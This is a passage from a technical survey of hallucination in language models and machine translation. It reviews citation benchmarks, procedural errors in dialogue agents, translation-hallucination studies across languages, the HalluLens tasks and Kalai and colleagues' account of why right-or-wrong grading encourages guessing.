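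| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% | 76.8% |

A true statement with a faulty citation counts as a hallucination, so an average of 60% does not mean that 60% of what Claude said was false. For legal claims, the instructions tell the judge to reject a citation if any detail is wrong, such as the year, and to reject a claim that the source supports only in part. The instructions for research and medicine are similar. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims from research conversations, it agreed with two human annotators 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was right, but 87.9% of the time on whether the source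 supported the claim. On the second question, the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

Web search helped most with finding real sources. On research questions, it cut the share of claims with faulty references from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Even with search, the cited sources didn't support 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's, partly because the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they retrieved, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs.

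Hallucination rates rose over the three turns in law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their earlier mistakes. They found some direct evidence for this in research conversations, where 4% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later, depending on the model. Most did not reappear, however, and rates may also have risen because the follow-up questions demanded finer detail than the opening ones. Correcting the first reply and rerunning the rest of the conversation would help separate the two explanations. In coding, rates fell from turn to turn, probably because conversations that began with a whole program narrowed to a single function, which gave models fewer opportunities to hallucinate.

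Models' errors also depended on the type of knowledge tested. In a separate test of 350 short questions, the researchers asked about obscure items and invented ones, such as a nonexistent Mount Everbriar. They used the same question templates for obscure and invented artworks, and did the same for research papers. Models tended to decline questions about invented items but guess at obscure ones, such as the dimensions of a painting by a little-known artist. The researchers suspect that an obscure item appears in the training data just enough to make a guess worthwhile, while an invented one doesn't appear at all. In the main benchmark, most models also made fewer errors in Python than in less common languages such as Elixir.

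The models tested came out between August and December 2025. GPT-5.2, without extended reasoning, averaged 58.8%, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5, released four months earlier. The best models of late 2026 probably make fewer errors than the table shows.

### Departures from a procedure

In October 2026 Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026), in *DIALFORK*, applied the word "hallucination" to a different kind of failure. A customer-service agent usually has a procedure to follow, and it can depart from that procedure without saying anything false. They call this *procedural hallucination* and describe the intended procedure as

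$$\mathcal{W} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \delta, \mathcal{O})$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of stages in the conversation, $\mathcal{A}$ the actions available to the agent, $\delta$ the rule that determines the next stage from the current one and the user's input, and $\mathcal{O}$ the goal. Suppose a user named Mark wants to view an apartment and has just given his name. The agent should now ask which apartment. The benchmark has four ways for it to go wrong:

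| Fault | What the agent does next |
|---|---|
| It follows the wrong procedure | Starts an apartment search and asks for a budget |
| It skips, repeats or reorders steps | Announces that the viewing is booked |
| It pursues another goal | Suggests co-living instead |
| An extra rule interferes with the goal | Asks Mark to confirm that his name is Mark |

To build the dataset, the researchers had two copies of an open language model play agent and user in 24 tasks, which produced 2,134 conversations that followed the procedure. They then replayed each conversation and, at one of four points, inserted an instruction that made the agent commit one of four faults. This gave 16 altered versions of each conversation, and 36,278 conversations in all, including the originals. Thirty people rated how well a sample of the conversations followed the procedure, without knowing how each had been made.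 For the first three faults, the average rating was 14 out of 100 when the fault began at the earliest point and 58 when it began at the latest, compared with 94 for unaltered conversations.

The benchmark tests methods for detecting such failures. It cannot show how often real agents fail in these ways, because the researchers induced every failure. The dialogue-level results support treating procedure separately from wording, because a metric that compares the order in which conversations unfold matched the intended ranking better than metrics based on similarity of meaning.

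The term "hallucination" does not fit all four faults well. Announcing a booking that nobody has made is a false statement, and any definition that takes the state of the booking system into account would cover it. Suggesting co-living makes no claim that could be true or false, and Liu and colleagues would call it a planning error. The way the researchers built the dataset makes the label fit even less well, because the altered agents were obeying an instruction in their input. Their replies depart from the original procedure but are consistent with that instruction.

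One practical argument for the broader usage is that a customer who turns up for a viewing that was never arranged has the same problem whether the agent misstated a fact or skipped a step. But a single hallucination rate for both errors would not show which one needed fixing. Better access to facts might stop an agent from inventing an apartment's rent, but it would not help an agent that had the right facts and did not ask which apartment Mark wanted to see.

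## Errors in machine translation

A translation should convey everything in the source sentence and nothing else. Programs built for translation rarely depart far from the source. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) cites hallucination rates of 0.2% to 2% on text similar to the training data. Because hallucinations are so rare, researchers usually provoke them or search for them among huge numbers of translations, and the percentages they report mean little unless the reader knows which method they used.

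### Three kinds of hallucination

Guerreiro and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for output that is detached from the source. The first three rows below show outputs they collected from German-English systems, with the German text given in English. The last two rows are invented examples.

| Error | Meaning of the source | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory hallucination | When the rules rule out a compromise, people speak of aporia | "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." |
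| Strongly detached hallucination | Bus and underground tickets cost too much, above all in Stockholm | "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm", near the railway station. |
| Fully detached hallucination | Move into your room, open the window, breathe in and marvel at the view | "The staff were very friendly and helpful." |
| Omission | The Stockholm sentence again | Tickets cost too much. |
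| Wrong name | The Stockholm sentence again | Bus and underground tickets cost too much, above all in Oslo. |

An oscillatory hallucination wrongly repeats words or phrases. The two detached kinds are fluent, but one keeps part of the source, such as the city in the Stockholm example, and the other keeps none of it.

In other text generation tasks, "Oslo" would be an intrinsic hallucination. Guerreiro and colleagues classify it as an ordinary translation error because it is evidently a failed translation of the name. They also classify omissions as ordinary errors, although some earlier researchers had called them hallucinations. As evidence for the distinction, they note that automatic detectors responded differently to hallucinations and ordinary errors in a set of 3,415 annotated translations. The distinction is based on how an error arises, not on how much harm it does. A reader will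 probably notice that something is wrong with the aporia sentence, but has no reason to doubt "Oslo".

### Breaking a translation with one word

Much of the early research provoked hallucinations deliberately. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, a Google paper that later work cites as Lee et al., showed that a small change to a sentence could produce a translation unrelated to it. *Hallucination*, an online summary of the paper, describes the procedure:

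1. Translate German sentences into English and discard the poor translations. The measure is a version of BLEU that counts only single words and two-word runs, and a translation must score above 0.09.
2. Insert one token into the German sentence. It may be common, rare, in between or a punctuation mark, and it may go at the beginning, at or near the end, or at a random point in the middle.
3. Translate the altered sentence. If the new translation shares almost no words with the old one (a score of 0.01 or less), count it as a hallucination.

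The researchers could break 73% of the test sentences this way when the model took the most probable word at each step, and 48% when it used beam search, which keeps several partial translations and picks the best at the end. They tried many tokens in several positions, so these figures count every sentence that at least one attempt could break. A stray word in ordinary use would cause far fewer failures.

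The main model was a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one token at a time. A small Transformer, the design today's language models are based on, hallucinated about 15% of the time. Adding altered sentences to the training data reduced hallucinations more than any other remedy the researchers tried, but it protected best against the kinds of token and position used in that training. The researchers did not establish why a single token had such an effect.

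### Memorized sentences

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, proposed that the fragile sentences are ones the model has memorized. They trained ten Transformers, each on a different random selection of about 101,000 German-English sentence pairs from a collection of 160,000. For each pair $i$ they then calculated

$$\text{mem}(i) = \mathbb{E}[M_i \mid i \text{ in the training data}] - \mathbb{E}[M_i \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

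where $M_i$ measures how closely a model's translation of the German sentence matches the reference. The value is high if models translate the sentence well only when they have trained on it. One pair with a value of 0.94 consists of "mjam" four times in German and "gobble" four times in English. No other sentence in the collection would teach a model that.

The researchers took the 100 most memorized sentences and 100 random ones, and added each of 30 common tokens, one at a time, to the start of every sentence. At least one token caused a hallucination for 51 of the memorized sentences, but for only one of the random sentences. Across all insertions, there were 431 hallucinations for the memorized sentences and one for the random sentences.

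The results depended on how memorization was measured. These results use chrF, which counts matching runs of characters. With BLEU as $M_i$, the count was 42 sentences to 2, and when only an exact match with the reference counted, it was 8 to 4. The memorized sentences also include chants and sums, and their unusual form may be part of what makes them fragile. Separating the two causes would require equally unusual sentences that the models had not memorized.

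### Mismatched training pairs

Memorization does not explain why a model hallucinates on an unaltered sentence. Raunak and colleagues attributed these hallucinations to the training data, as researchers working on tables and dialogue have done. Translation models learn from *parallel text*, sentences paired with their translations. Programs collect much of this text by searching the web for matching sentences, and some of the matches are wrong.

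To test the idea, they added 21,000 wrong pairs to the 160,000 in their collection, about 12% of the total. They did so in four ways, trained a model on each version, and checked its translations of the same 21 sentences by hand:

| Wrong pairs added | Hallucinations, German to English | Hallucinations, English to German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| 21,000 different sources, each with a different translation | 7 | 3 |
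| 21 translations, each paired with 1,000 different sources | 9 | 2 |
| 21 sources, each paired with 1,000 different translations | 16, all oscillatory | 10, all oscillatory |
| 21 pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | Model reproduces the wrong translations | Model reproduces the wrong translations |

A model trained on data that paired one translation with many source sentences learned to produce that translation for sentences it had never seen. When translating into English, the model hallucinated nine times, and eight of those outputs were exact copies of a training sentence. It translated a German remark about an unpleasant situation to be avoided in future as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this".

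Pairing one source with many translations produced loops instead. The source doesn't help the model predict which of 1,000 unrelated sentences comes next, so the model probably falls back on phrases common to many of them. Its translation of the same German remark begins "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades" and continues with similar phrases. Raunak and colleagues suggest that this kind of noise makes the part of the network that produces the output unstable, but they did not test this. The 21 test sentences were the same ones that had been paired with 1,000 wrong translations, so the loops may not occur with other sentences.

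The damage barely changed the models' scores on BLEU, a standard metric. On an ordinary German-English test set, the model trained on clean data scored 33.65 and the four others scored between 33.26 and 34.03, so a developer who looked only at BLEU would have no reason to inspect the training data.

Hallucinations can also multiply when one model generates training data for another. In *backtranslation*, a model translates text in the target language back into the source language to create extra training pairs. Raunak and colleagues used their English-German models to translate a million English sentences this way and counted likely hallucinations automatically. The model trained with 21 recurring wrong translations produced 7,280 likely hallucinations, while the one trained with 21 repeated pairs produced 12. They also used German-English models to retranslate the original training sentences,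 as developers do for distillation. The count rose from 41 in the original data to 120 with the clean model and 688 with the model trained on recurring wrong translations. The counting method missed most oscillatory output, so it probably understates the effect of noise that causes loops.

### Rates by language

These experiments used a single pair of languages, both with plenty of parallel text. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, examined more than 100 translation directions. They mainly tested the M2M models, which translate between 100 languages, and SMaLL100, a small model distilled from the largest M2M model. They paired 32 languages with English in both directions and had the models translate sentences from Wikipedia. Software flagged a translation as a hallucination if the source had contributed unusually little to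 it or if the translation repeated phrases. The table gives average hallucination rates by amount of parallel text, with medians in brackets for the languages that have the least.

| Model | Parameters | Low-resource (16 directions) | Mid-resource (38) | High-resource (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M, small | 418 million | 15.20% (2.86%) | 0.254% | 0.025% |
| M2M, medium | 1.2 billion | 12.53% (1.42%) | 0.110% | 0.010% |
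| M2M, large | 12 billion | 11.22% (2.19%) | 0.034% | 0% |
| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 2.35% (0.57%) | 0.055% | 0.005% |

A few translation directions account for most of the hallucinations, which is why the averages and medians differ. In directions with little or no parallel text, such as Romanian to Armenian and Afrikaans to Zulu, the medium M2M model hallucinated in nearly half of its translations. Models also hallucinated more often when translating out of English than into it. The small model's average rate was 6.2% out of English and 1.8% into English.

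Increasing model size helped most where hallucinations were already rare. In low-resource languages, SMaLL100 hallucinated much less than models many times larger. It was trained on a more even mix of languages, and its decoder has 3 layers instead of 12, which may force it to rely more on the source. Guerreiro and colleagues did not test these two differences separately, and they warn that staying closer to the source did not always improve SMaLL100's translations.

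Some hallucinations could be traced to bad training pairs, which is consistent with the noise experiments. More than one in eight of the Tamil hallucinations contained toxic language, often the same text for many unrelated sources. The researchers found exact copies of this text among the reference translations in the web data used to train the models. SMaLL100 had learned some of it from the model it imitated.

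Medical text did not consistently increase hallucinations in M2M. Earlier studies found more hallucinations on specialist subjects, but they used smaller models trained on a single kind of text, whereas M2M was trained on 7.5 billion sentence pairs from across the web.

Guerreiro and colleagues also tested the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, but could not measure its hallucinations in the same way because they had no access to its internal workings. Instead, they slightly altered English sentences with misspellings, extra tokens and wrong capitals, and had ChatGPT translate them into 31 languages. Hallucinations were rare, averaging 0.06% for low-resource languages and 0.18% for mid-resource ones, compared with 0.30% and 0.02% for the largest M2M model.

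When ChatGPT failed, it wrote in the wrong language, added text, or refused to translate, in one case stating that an English sentence could not be translated into Vietnamese. It never produced the character loops common in the other models. Most of its hallucinations disappeared when the researchers asked again, which suggests that the model could translate these sentences and that the errors came from chance in word selection.

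### HalloMTBench and the sentences that models get wrong

By 2025, leading language models had hallucination rates close to zero on the older tests. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, October 2025) therefore introduced a harder test, HalloMTBench, built around the failures that had appeared with ChatGPT. It separates *instruction detachment*, in which a model does not carry out the task, from *source detachment*, in which it translates into the right language but departs from the source's content.

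| Class | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction detachment | Untranslated text | Told to translate a chat message into Chinese, the model rewords it in English |
| Instruction detachment | Wrong language | Told to write Japanese, the model writes Chinese |
| Source detachment | Addition | A TV box that someone "got" becomes one bought on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site |
| Source detachment | Repetition | After translating a sentence about a hotel, the model repeats one character over and over |

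Instruction detachment, like procedural errors in dialogue, fits the term "hallucination" only loosely. If a user asks for Portuguese and gets a correct Spanish translation, the output is useless to them but contains nothing false.

Wu and colleagues collected about 4 million English sentences and had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max each translate all of them. The translations covered 11 languages in total, all with plenty of training text. Three other language models then judged the roughly 16 million translations, and five linguists checked those that at least two judges had flagged. This left 5,435 hallucinations, or about one for every 3,000 translations.

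The researchers then gave the sentences behind those 5,435 cases to 17 models. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest hallucination rate, 33.19%, and Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small translation model from ByteDance, had the highest, 83.99%. The other rates were all below 58%. These rates don't estimate how often hallucinations occur in everyday use, because the test includes only sentences that a model had already failed on. The full collection gives a better idea of everyday frequency. Its hallucination rate peaked at about 0.24% for texts under 50 characters, was lowest between 100 and 499 characters, and then rose again with length.

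The ranking of the models is uncertain too. The test sentences were chosen partly because four of the 17 models had failed on them, which puts those four at a disadvantage. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked close behind GPT-4o-mini, were also two of the three judges. The judges agreed with the linguists on 93.68% of additions and on nearly all other errors, but this check used only hallucinations that the same judges had found, so it cannot measure how often they would wrongly flag a good translation.

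False alarms are a particular concern in the wrong-language category, which made up 69.2% of GPT-4o-mini's hallucinations and 66.8% of Gemini's. The models usually confused similar languages, writing Spanish instead of Portuguese or Chinese instead of Japanese. A very short text can be correct in both languages. In the benchmark's own example, a model was asked to translate "Small arms", followed by two dates, into Japanese. Wu and colleagues count its answer, 小型武器 with the dates, as Chinese, but 小型武器 is also the normal Japanese term, and the two languages write dates the same way.

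### Small additions, and when they are legitimate

An addition of one or two words is harder to find than a translation in the wrong language. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (April 2026), Vasileva and Sim studied such additions at Language Weaver, a commercial translation provider. They proposed a new category, *minimally detached*, for fluent, largely correct translations that contain a couple of words with no basis in the source.

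Machine translation can add information that is not in the source. In one example, the Dutch translation of an English warning about the acceleration of "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" replaces "its" with "North Korea's". The guess is plausible and may well be right, but the English sentence does not name a country, and naming the wrong one could cause a diplomatic problem. Other additions are more trivial, such as when a sea view in a holiday listing became a "breathtaking" one in Italian.

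Human translators also add words to help readers who lack the original audience's background, a practice called *explicitation*. Vasileva and Sim found language models doing this well. One Italian translation expanded "NSW" to "New South Wales". Another replaced "A&E", the British name for a hospital emergency department, with the ordinary Italian term. A third turned "Al's was around the corner" into a sentence about Al's shop.

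Whether an added word is an error can depend on the surrounding text. "NSW" stands for New South Wales whenever it refers to the Australian state, but Al's could be a bar, so "shop" is right only if something else in the text indicates one. By the same test, "North Korea's" would be acceptable in an article about North Korea. A metric that receives one sentence at a time cannot apply this test. In Liu and colleagues' terms, the judgment depends on whether the reference world is the sentence or the whole document.

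Vasileva and Sim tried two detectors, MTQE and CheckAlign. MTQE is a neural network that estimates translation quality, which they trained further on artificial examples of additions. CheckAlign links each word of the translation to its counterpart in the source and raises an alarm if two or more consecutive words have none. They also combined the two by accepting an alarm from either. The table shows precision (the share of alarms that were correct) followed by recall (the share of additions found).

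| Test set | Additions | MTQE | CheckAlign | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst outputs from a 2024 translation contest | 54 | 0.86 / 0.80 | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 1.00 |
| Problems noted by the company's developers | 239 | 0.98 / 0.54 | 0.20 / 0.34 | 0.36 / 0.75 |
| Small additions, English to Italian | 22 | 1.00 / 0.18 | 0.22 / 0.77 | 0.22 / 0.77 |

The excellent contest results come from an easy test, because the researchers kept only translations with very low or perfect scores, which are easy to tell apart. Many of the low-scoring translations were refusals to translate swear words or threats. Of 22 small additions, MTQE found 4 and raised no false alarms, while CheckAlign found 17 and raised 59 false alarms. CheckAlign did not check for single-word additions because doing so would have produced too many alarms to be useful.

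Only 3 of the detector's 59 false alarms were explicitation, in which a translation adds helpful explanation. Most of the others came from faulty word links or ordinary differences between languages, as when English "get" became three words in Italian. Explicitation may account for a larger share now, because the 197 test translations date from 2023 and the New South Wales and A&E examples come from newer models. The recall figures are also rough, because they are based on only 22 additions.

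CheckAlign also found 61% of the hallucinations in the German-English data that Guerreiro and colleagues published in 2022. Vasileva and Sim noticed that 104 of those translations read "The staff were very friendly and helpful" and thought the data looked artificial. The noise experiments suggest a simpler explanation, which is that a model that has seen the same stock sentence paired with many unrelated sources will produce it for new ones. This sentence could come from many hotel reviews.

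### Low-resource languages in 2026

HalloMTBench covers only languages with plenty of text. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested commercial systems on COVID-19 material in 36 languages, many of them spoken in places where aid agencies work. When researchers assembled these texts in 2020, no commercial system covered more than half of the languages. Now each of the 36 is covered by at least one system.

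Translation systems do not always produce usable translations for the languages they cover. Some systems had BLEU scores below 5 when translating into Dinka, a language of South Sudan, and some other low-resource languages. A score under 10 indicates an "almost useless" translation. Bansal and colleagues take such scores from language models as a sign of hallucination. A low score does not prove hallucination, since BLEU also penalises clumsy but faithful translations, but few translations are likely to be faithful when scores are this low. Dinka, Kanuri and Nigerian Fulfulde had the worst problems. As in 2023, translating out of English was harder than translating into it.

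Instruction detachment also occurred here. When told to translate into Kurmanji, one of the main varieties of Kurdish, GPT-5.4 and Gemini wrote all of their output in another variety, Sorani. The two use different scripts in most places, so many Kurmanji readers could not read the result. Google Translate had the highest scores for most low-resource languages, and language models were seldom the best choice. However, the test used small, cheap Gemini and Claude models (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5), and the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

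Everyday Sinhala, the most widely spoken language of Sri Lanka, often leaves out the subject of a sentence. English grammar usually requires one, so a translation system has to add it and may pick the wrong person. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, trained a hallucination detector for Sinhala-English translation. No labelled hallucinations existed for this pair, so they made their own by corrupting correct English translations. They swapped names, changed numbers, replaced words with their opposites, exchanged subject and object, or had a translation model rewrite the sentence at a setting that makes its word choices erratic.

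The detector marks individual words, with an F1 of 0.841 on held-out artificial errors. Every artificial error was an edit to the English, so the detector might have learned to spot odd English without using the Sinhala. To test this, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke removed the Sinhala sentences or shuffled them among the translations. The area under the ROC curve for whole sentences fell from 0.970 to chance, so the detector depends on the source.

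They then ran the detector on eight real translation systems in October 2026, and the share of translations it flagged varied about tenfold between them. This does not mean that hallucination rates varied tenfold, because the detector flags a whole sentence if it marks one word as an error, and its training labels sometimes counted a harmless synonym, such as "stated" for "said", as an error. It also classes a swapped name as a strongly detached hallucination, which would be a mistranslation under the 2022 taxonomy, so its rates cannot be compared with those for the M2M models.

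## Errors in free-form writing with no source text

When a chatbot answers a question or writes a biography from memory, there is no table, passage or source sentence to compare its text with. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Without searching the web, each gave a different wrong title. ChatGPT named the right university but was off by one on the year. A checker can't find these errors from the question alone and has to look the answer up, and researchers disagree about where to look.

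### Facts about the world or facts in the training data

When there is no source text, generated text is usually checked against facts about the world. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as fluent text that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. Following earlier work, they divide factual errors into contradictions, such as naming Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia, and fabrications, such as naming Sarah Collins as the first person to travel to Mars.

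Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, call this problem "factuality" and reserve "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with what the model had access to. In their usage, an intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input and an extrinsic one is inconsistent with the training data. Their examples show how far the two standards can diverge:

| Case | Is the answer true? | Does HalluLens call it a hallucination? |
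|---|---|---|
| In late 2024, a model whose training data end in September 2023 says the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo | No | No, it matches the training data |
| A document puts the 2024 Olympics on Mars, and the model, asked what the document says, answers Paris | Yes | Yes, intrinsic |
| A user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that doesn't exist, and the model praises its collection | No | Yes, extrinsic |

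The main argument for the narrower definition is that the errors need different remedies. Newer data or a web search would correct the Olympics answer. Correcting the bookstore answer means getting the model to output "I don't know" when it lacks the information, which adds no knowledge to the model. Bang and colleagues add that people can dispute what is true of the world, whereas the training data are a fixed body of text.

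The definition also excludes any falsehood that some part of the training data supports, and a large enough collection of web pages supports many. Outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial model's training data, so an evaluator who adopts this standard can test only facts that the model has almost certainly seen or cannot have seen. An evaluator who checks statements against world facts can test any subject, including this week's news, but the score won't separate invention from outdated knowledge.

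Kalai and Vempala's 2024 theoretical framework goes further than HalluLens. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the framework defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues instead defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. Its mathematical results hold under both definitions because it assumes that the training data contain no errors.

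*TruthfulQA*, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2022, was for years a standard hallucination test. According to *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), it was meant to show whether models repeat common misconceptions. Models learn misconceptions from their training data, so Bang and colleagues classify it as a test of factuality. They also found its multiple-choice scoring unreliable. It marked Llama 3.1 wrong on more than 200 questions, about a quarter of the test, where the model's answer could have been right. For example, when asked what "WIKI" stands for, Llama said the word comes from the Hawaiian "wikiwiki", but the only answer scored as correct is that it doesn't stand for anything. The questions were probably in many models' training data, so high scores now mean little.

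### The three HalluLens tasks

HalluLens replaces the unseen training data with two assumptions: that models have read Wikipedia, and that they cannot have read about things that don't exist. It has three tasks for extrinsic hallucination:

- **PreciseWikiQA** asks 5,000 short questions that a language model writes from Wikipedia pages, ranging from obscure to prominent. Each evaluation uses new questions, so developers cannot train on them.
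- **LongWiki** asks for at least a paragraph, splits the answer into claims and checks them against Wikipedia, much as the metrics FActScore and SAFE check claims against their own sources.
- **NonExistentRefusal** asks about invented species, medicines, businesses, events and products. Any answer that treats them as real counts as a hallucination.

Another language model judges the answers. On samples that people checked, it was about 95% to 97% accurate at recognizing refusals and wrong answers. These are the results for five of the 13 models tested, all from 2024:

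| Model | Short questions refused | Wrong when it answered | Right, of all short questions | Long-answer claims supported | Invented things treated as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 52.6% | 71.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 31.6% | 56.9% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0% | 50.2% | 39.8% | 52.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 56.2% | 19.0% | 57.0% | 36.9% |
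| Mistral Nemo | 1.1% | 75.5% | 24.2% | 38.1% | 83.5% |

GPT-4o answered the most questions correctly, but it gave wrong answers to 43% of all short questions, compared with 12% for Llama 3.1 405B. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

Bang and colleagues call refusals on PreciseWikiQA "false" because the facts were presumably in the training data. But a model can't reproduce every fact it was trained on. The smallest Llama model refused 83% of the questions and got 48% of the rest wrong. It probably couldn't have correctly answered most of the questions it refused, in which case those refusals were justified.

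### Why error-free training data still lead to errors

Kalai and colleagues try to explain why models don't refuse more often. They start with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. They prove that a well-trained model will make errors after this stage even if every document is correct.

The proof compares writing with an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Divide all plausible statements into a set of valid ones, $\mathcal{V}$, and a set of errors, $\mathcal{E}$. The model gives each statement $x$ a probability $\hat p(x)$, and its error rate, $\text{err}$, is the total probability it gives to $\mathcal{E}$. Now build a test in which half the statements come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Use the model as a classifier by accepting a statement if $\hat p(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$.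 If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the test that it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

$$\text{err} \ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The classifier can go wrong in two ways, and both imply errors in writing:

1. It accepts a false statement. The model writes that statement with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, while the test includes it with a probability of only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$. The model therefore produces such statements at least twice as often as they occur in the test.
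2. It rejects valid statements. Suppose these make up 30% of real text. A calibrated model also places about 30% of its probability on statements below the threshold. The valid ones there can account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that, so the rest goes to errors.

The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration, the difference between the probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the probability real text gives them. Training tends to make $\delta$ small, because if it were large, rescaling those probabilities would reduce the training loss. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it has a large $\delta$ because it imitates real text poorly. The same pressure to match frequencies led the basketball systems to add winning streaks that their tables did not support.

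For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid responses to errors, $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, is only 2/364. A person's name doesn't predict their birthday, so if the date is missing from the training data, the classifier can't tell the right date from the wrong ones. Spelling does follow patterns, so models rarely misspell words.

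Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are missing from the training data with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The chance that the next observation will be new is roughly the share of observations that have occurred only once. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthday appears only once, roughly 20% of further birthday statements would concern people whose birthday has not appeared at all, and the model has to guess those. The birthdays that appear once are used only for the estimate, and the model may well have memorized them.

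Let $N$ be the number of training examples, $s$ the share of facts seen once, and $m$ the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The bound for such arbitrary facts is then

$$\text{err} \ \ge\ s - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \varepsilon_N, \qquad \varepsilon_N = \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The bound holds with at least 99% probability, and the correction $\varepsilon_N$ shrinks as the dataset grows. Kalai and colleagues' summary, that a 20% share leads to hallucinations on at least 20% of birthday facts, is accurate only for very large datasets. Ignoring $\delta$, the formula gives a lower bound of about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million.

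Models also make errors for reasons other than missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has only one. The model receives text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting individual letters hard. DeepSeek-R1, which spells words out before answering, counts the Ds correctly. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training data.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

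After pretraining, developers train a model further to be helpful and accurate, which removes many errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the rest persist partly because of how benchmarks score answers. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give some credit for admitting uncertainty.

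Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right. Under this scoring, guessing earns an average of 0.2 points and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better. The same is true for any chance above zero.

The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold $t$, deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, and give 0 for an abstention. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then earns on average

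$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p > t$. The table shows the average score for an unsure and a fairly confident model:

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Guess with a 20% chance | Guess with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 |

Exams have long penalized wrong answers, and so have some hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to do the same, because developers have little reason to improve a model's score on a specialist hallucination test if doing so lowers its scores on the benchmarks everybody compares. They also want each question to state the penalty, so that the same model can guess when the penalty is low and abstain when it is high.

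In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, gave the first answer if it judged that the two agreed, and otherwise abstained. (Semantic entropy, an uncertainty metric, also compares repeated answers.) The safeguard reduced wrong answers for all four models, but it also withheld some correct answers, so a developer who ranked model versions by accuracy would leave it out.

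### How short-answer tests score abstention

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 factual questions with short answers. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its two scores are the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempts that were correct. The share of wrong answers can be calculated in several ways, and each one has been called a hallucination rate.

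OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article that accompanied the first paper, gives results for two small models. The last two rows below follow from its figures:

| Measure | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Not attempted | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 75% | 26% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempts | 76% | 54% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |

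By accuracy, o4-mini is slightly better. By every measure of hallucination it is much worse.

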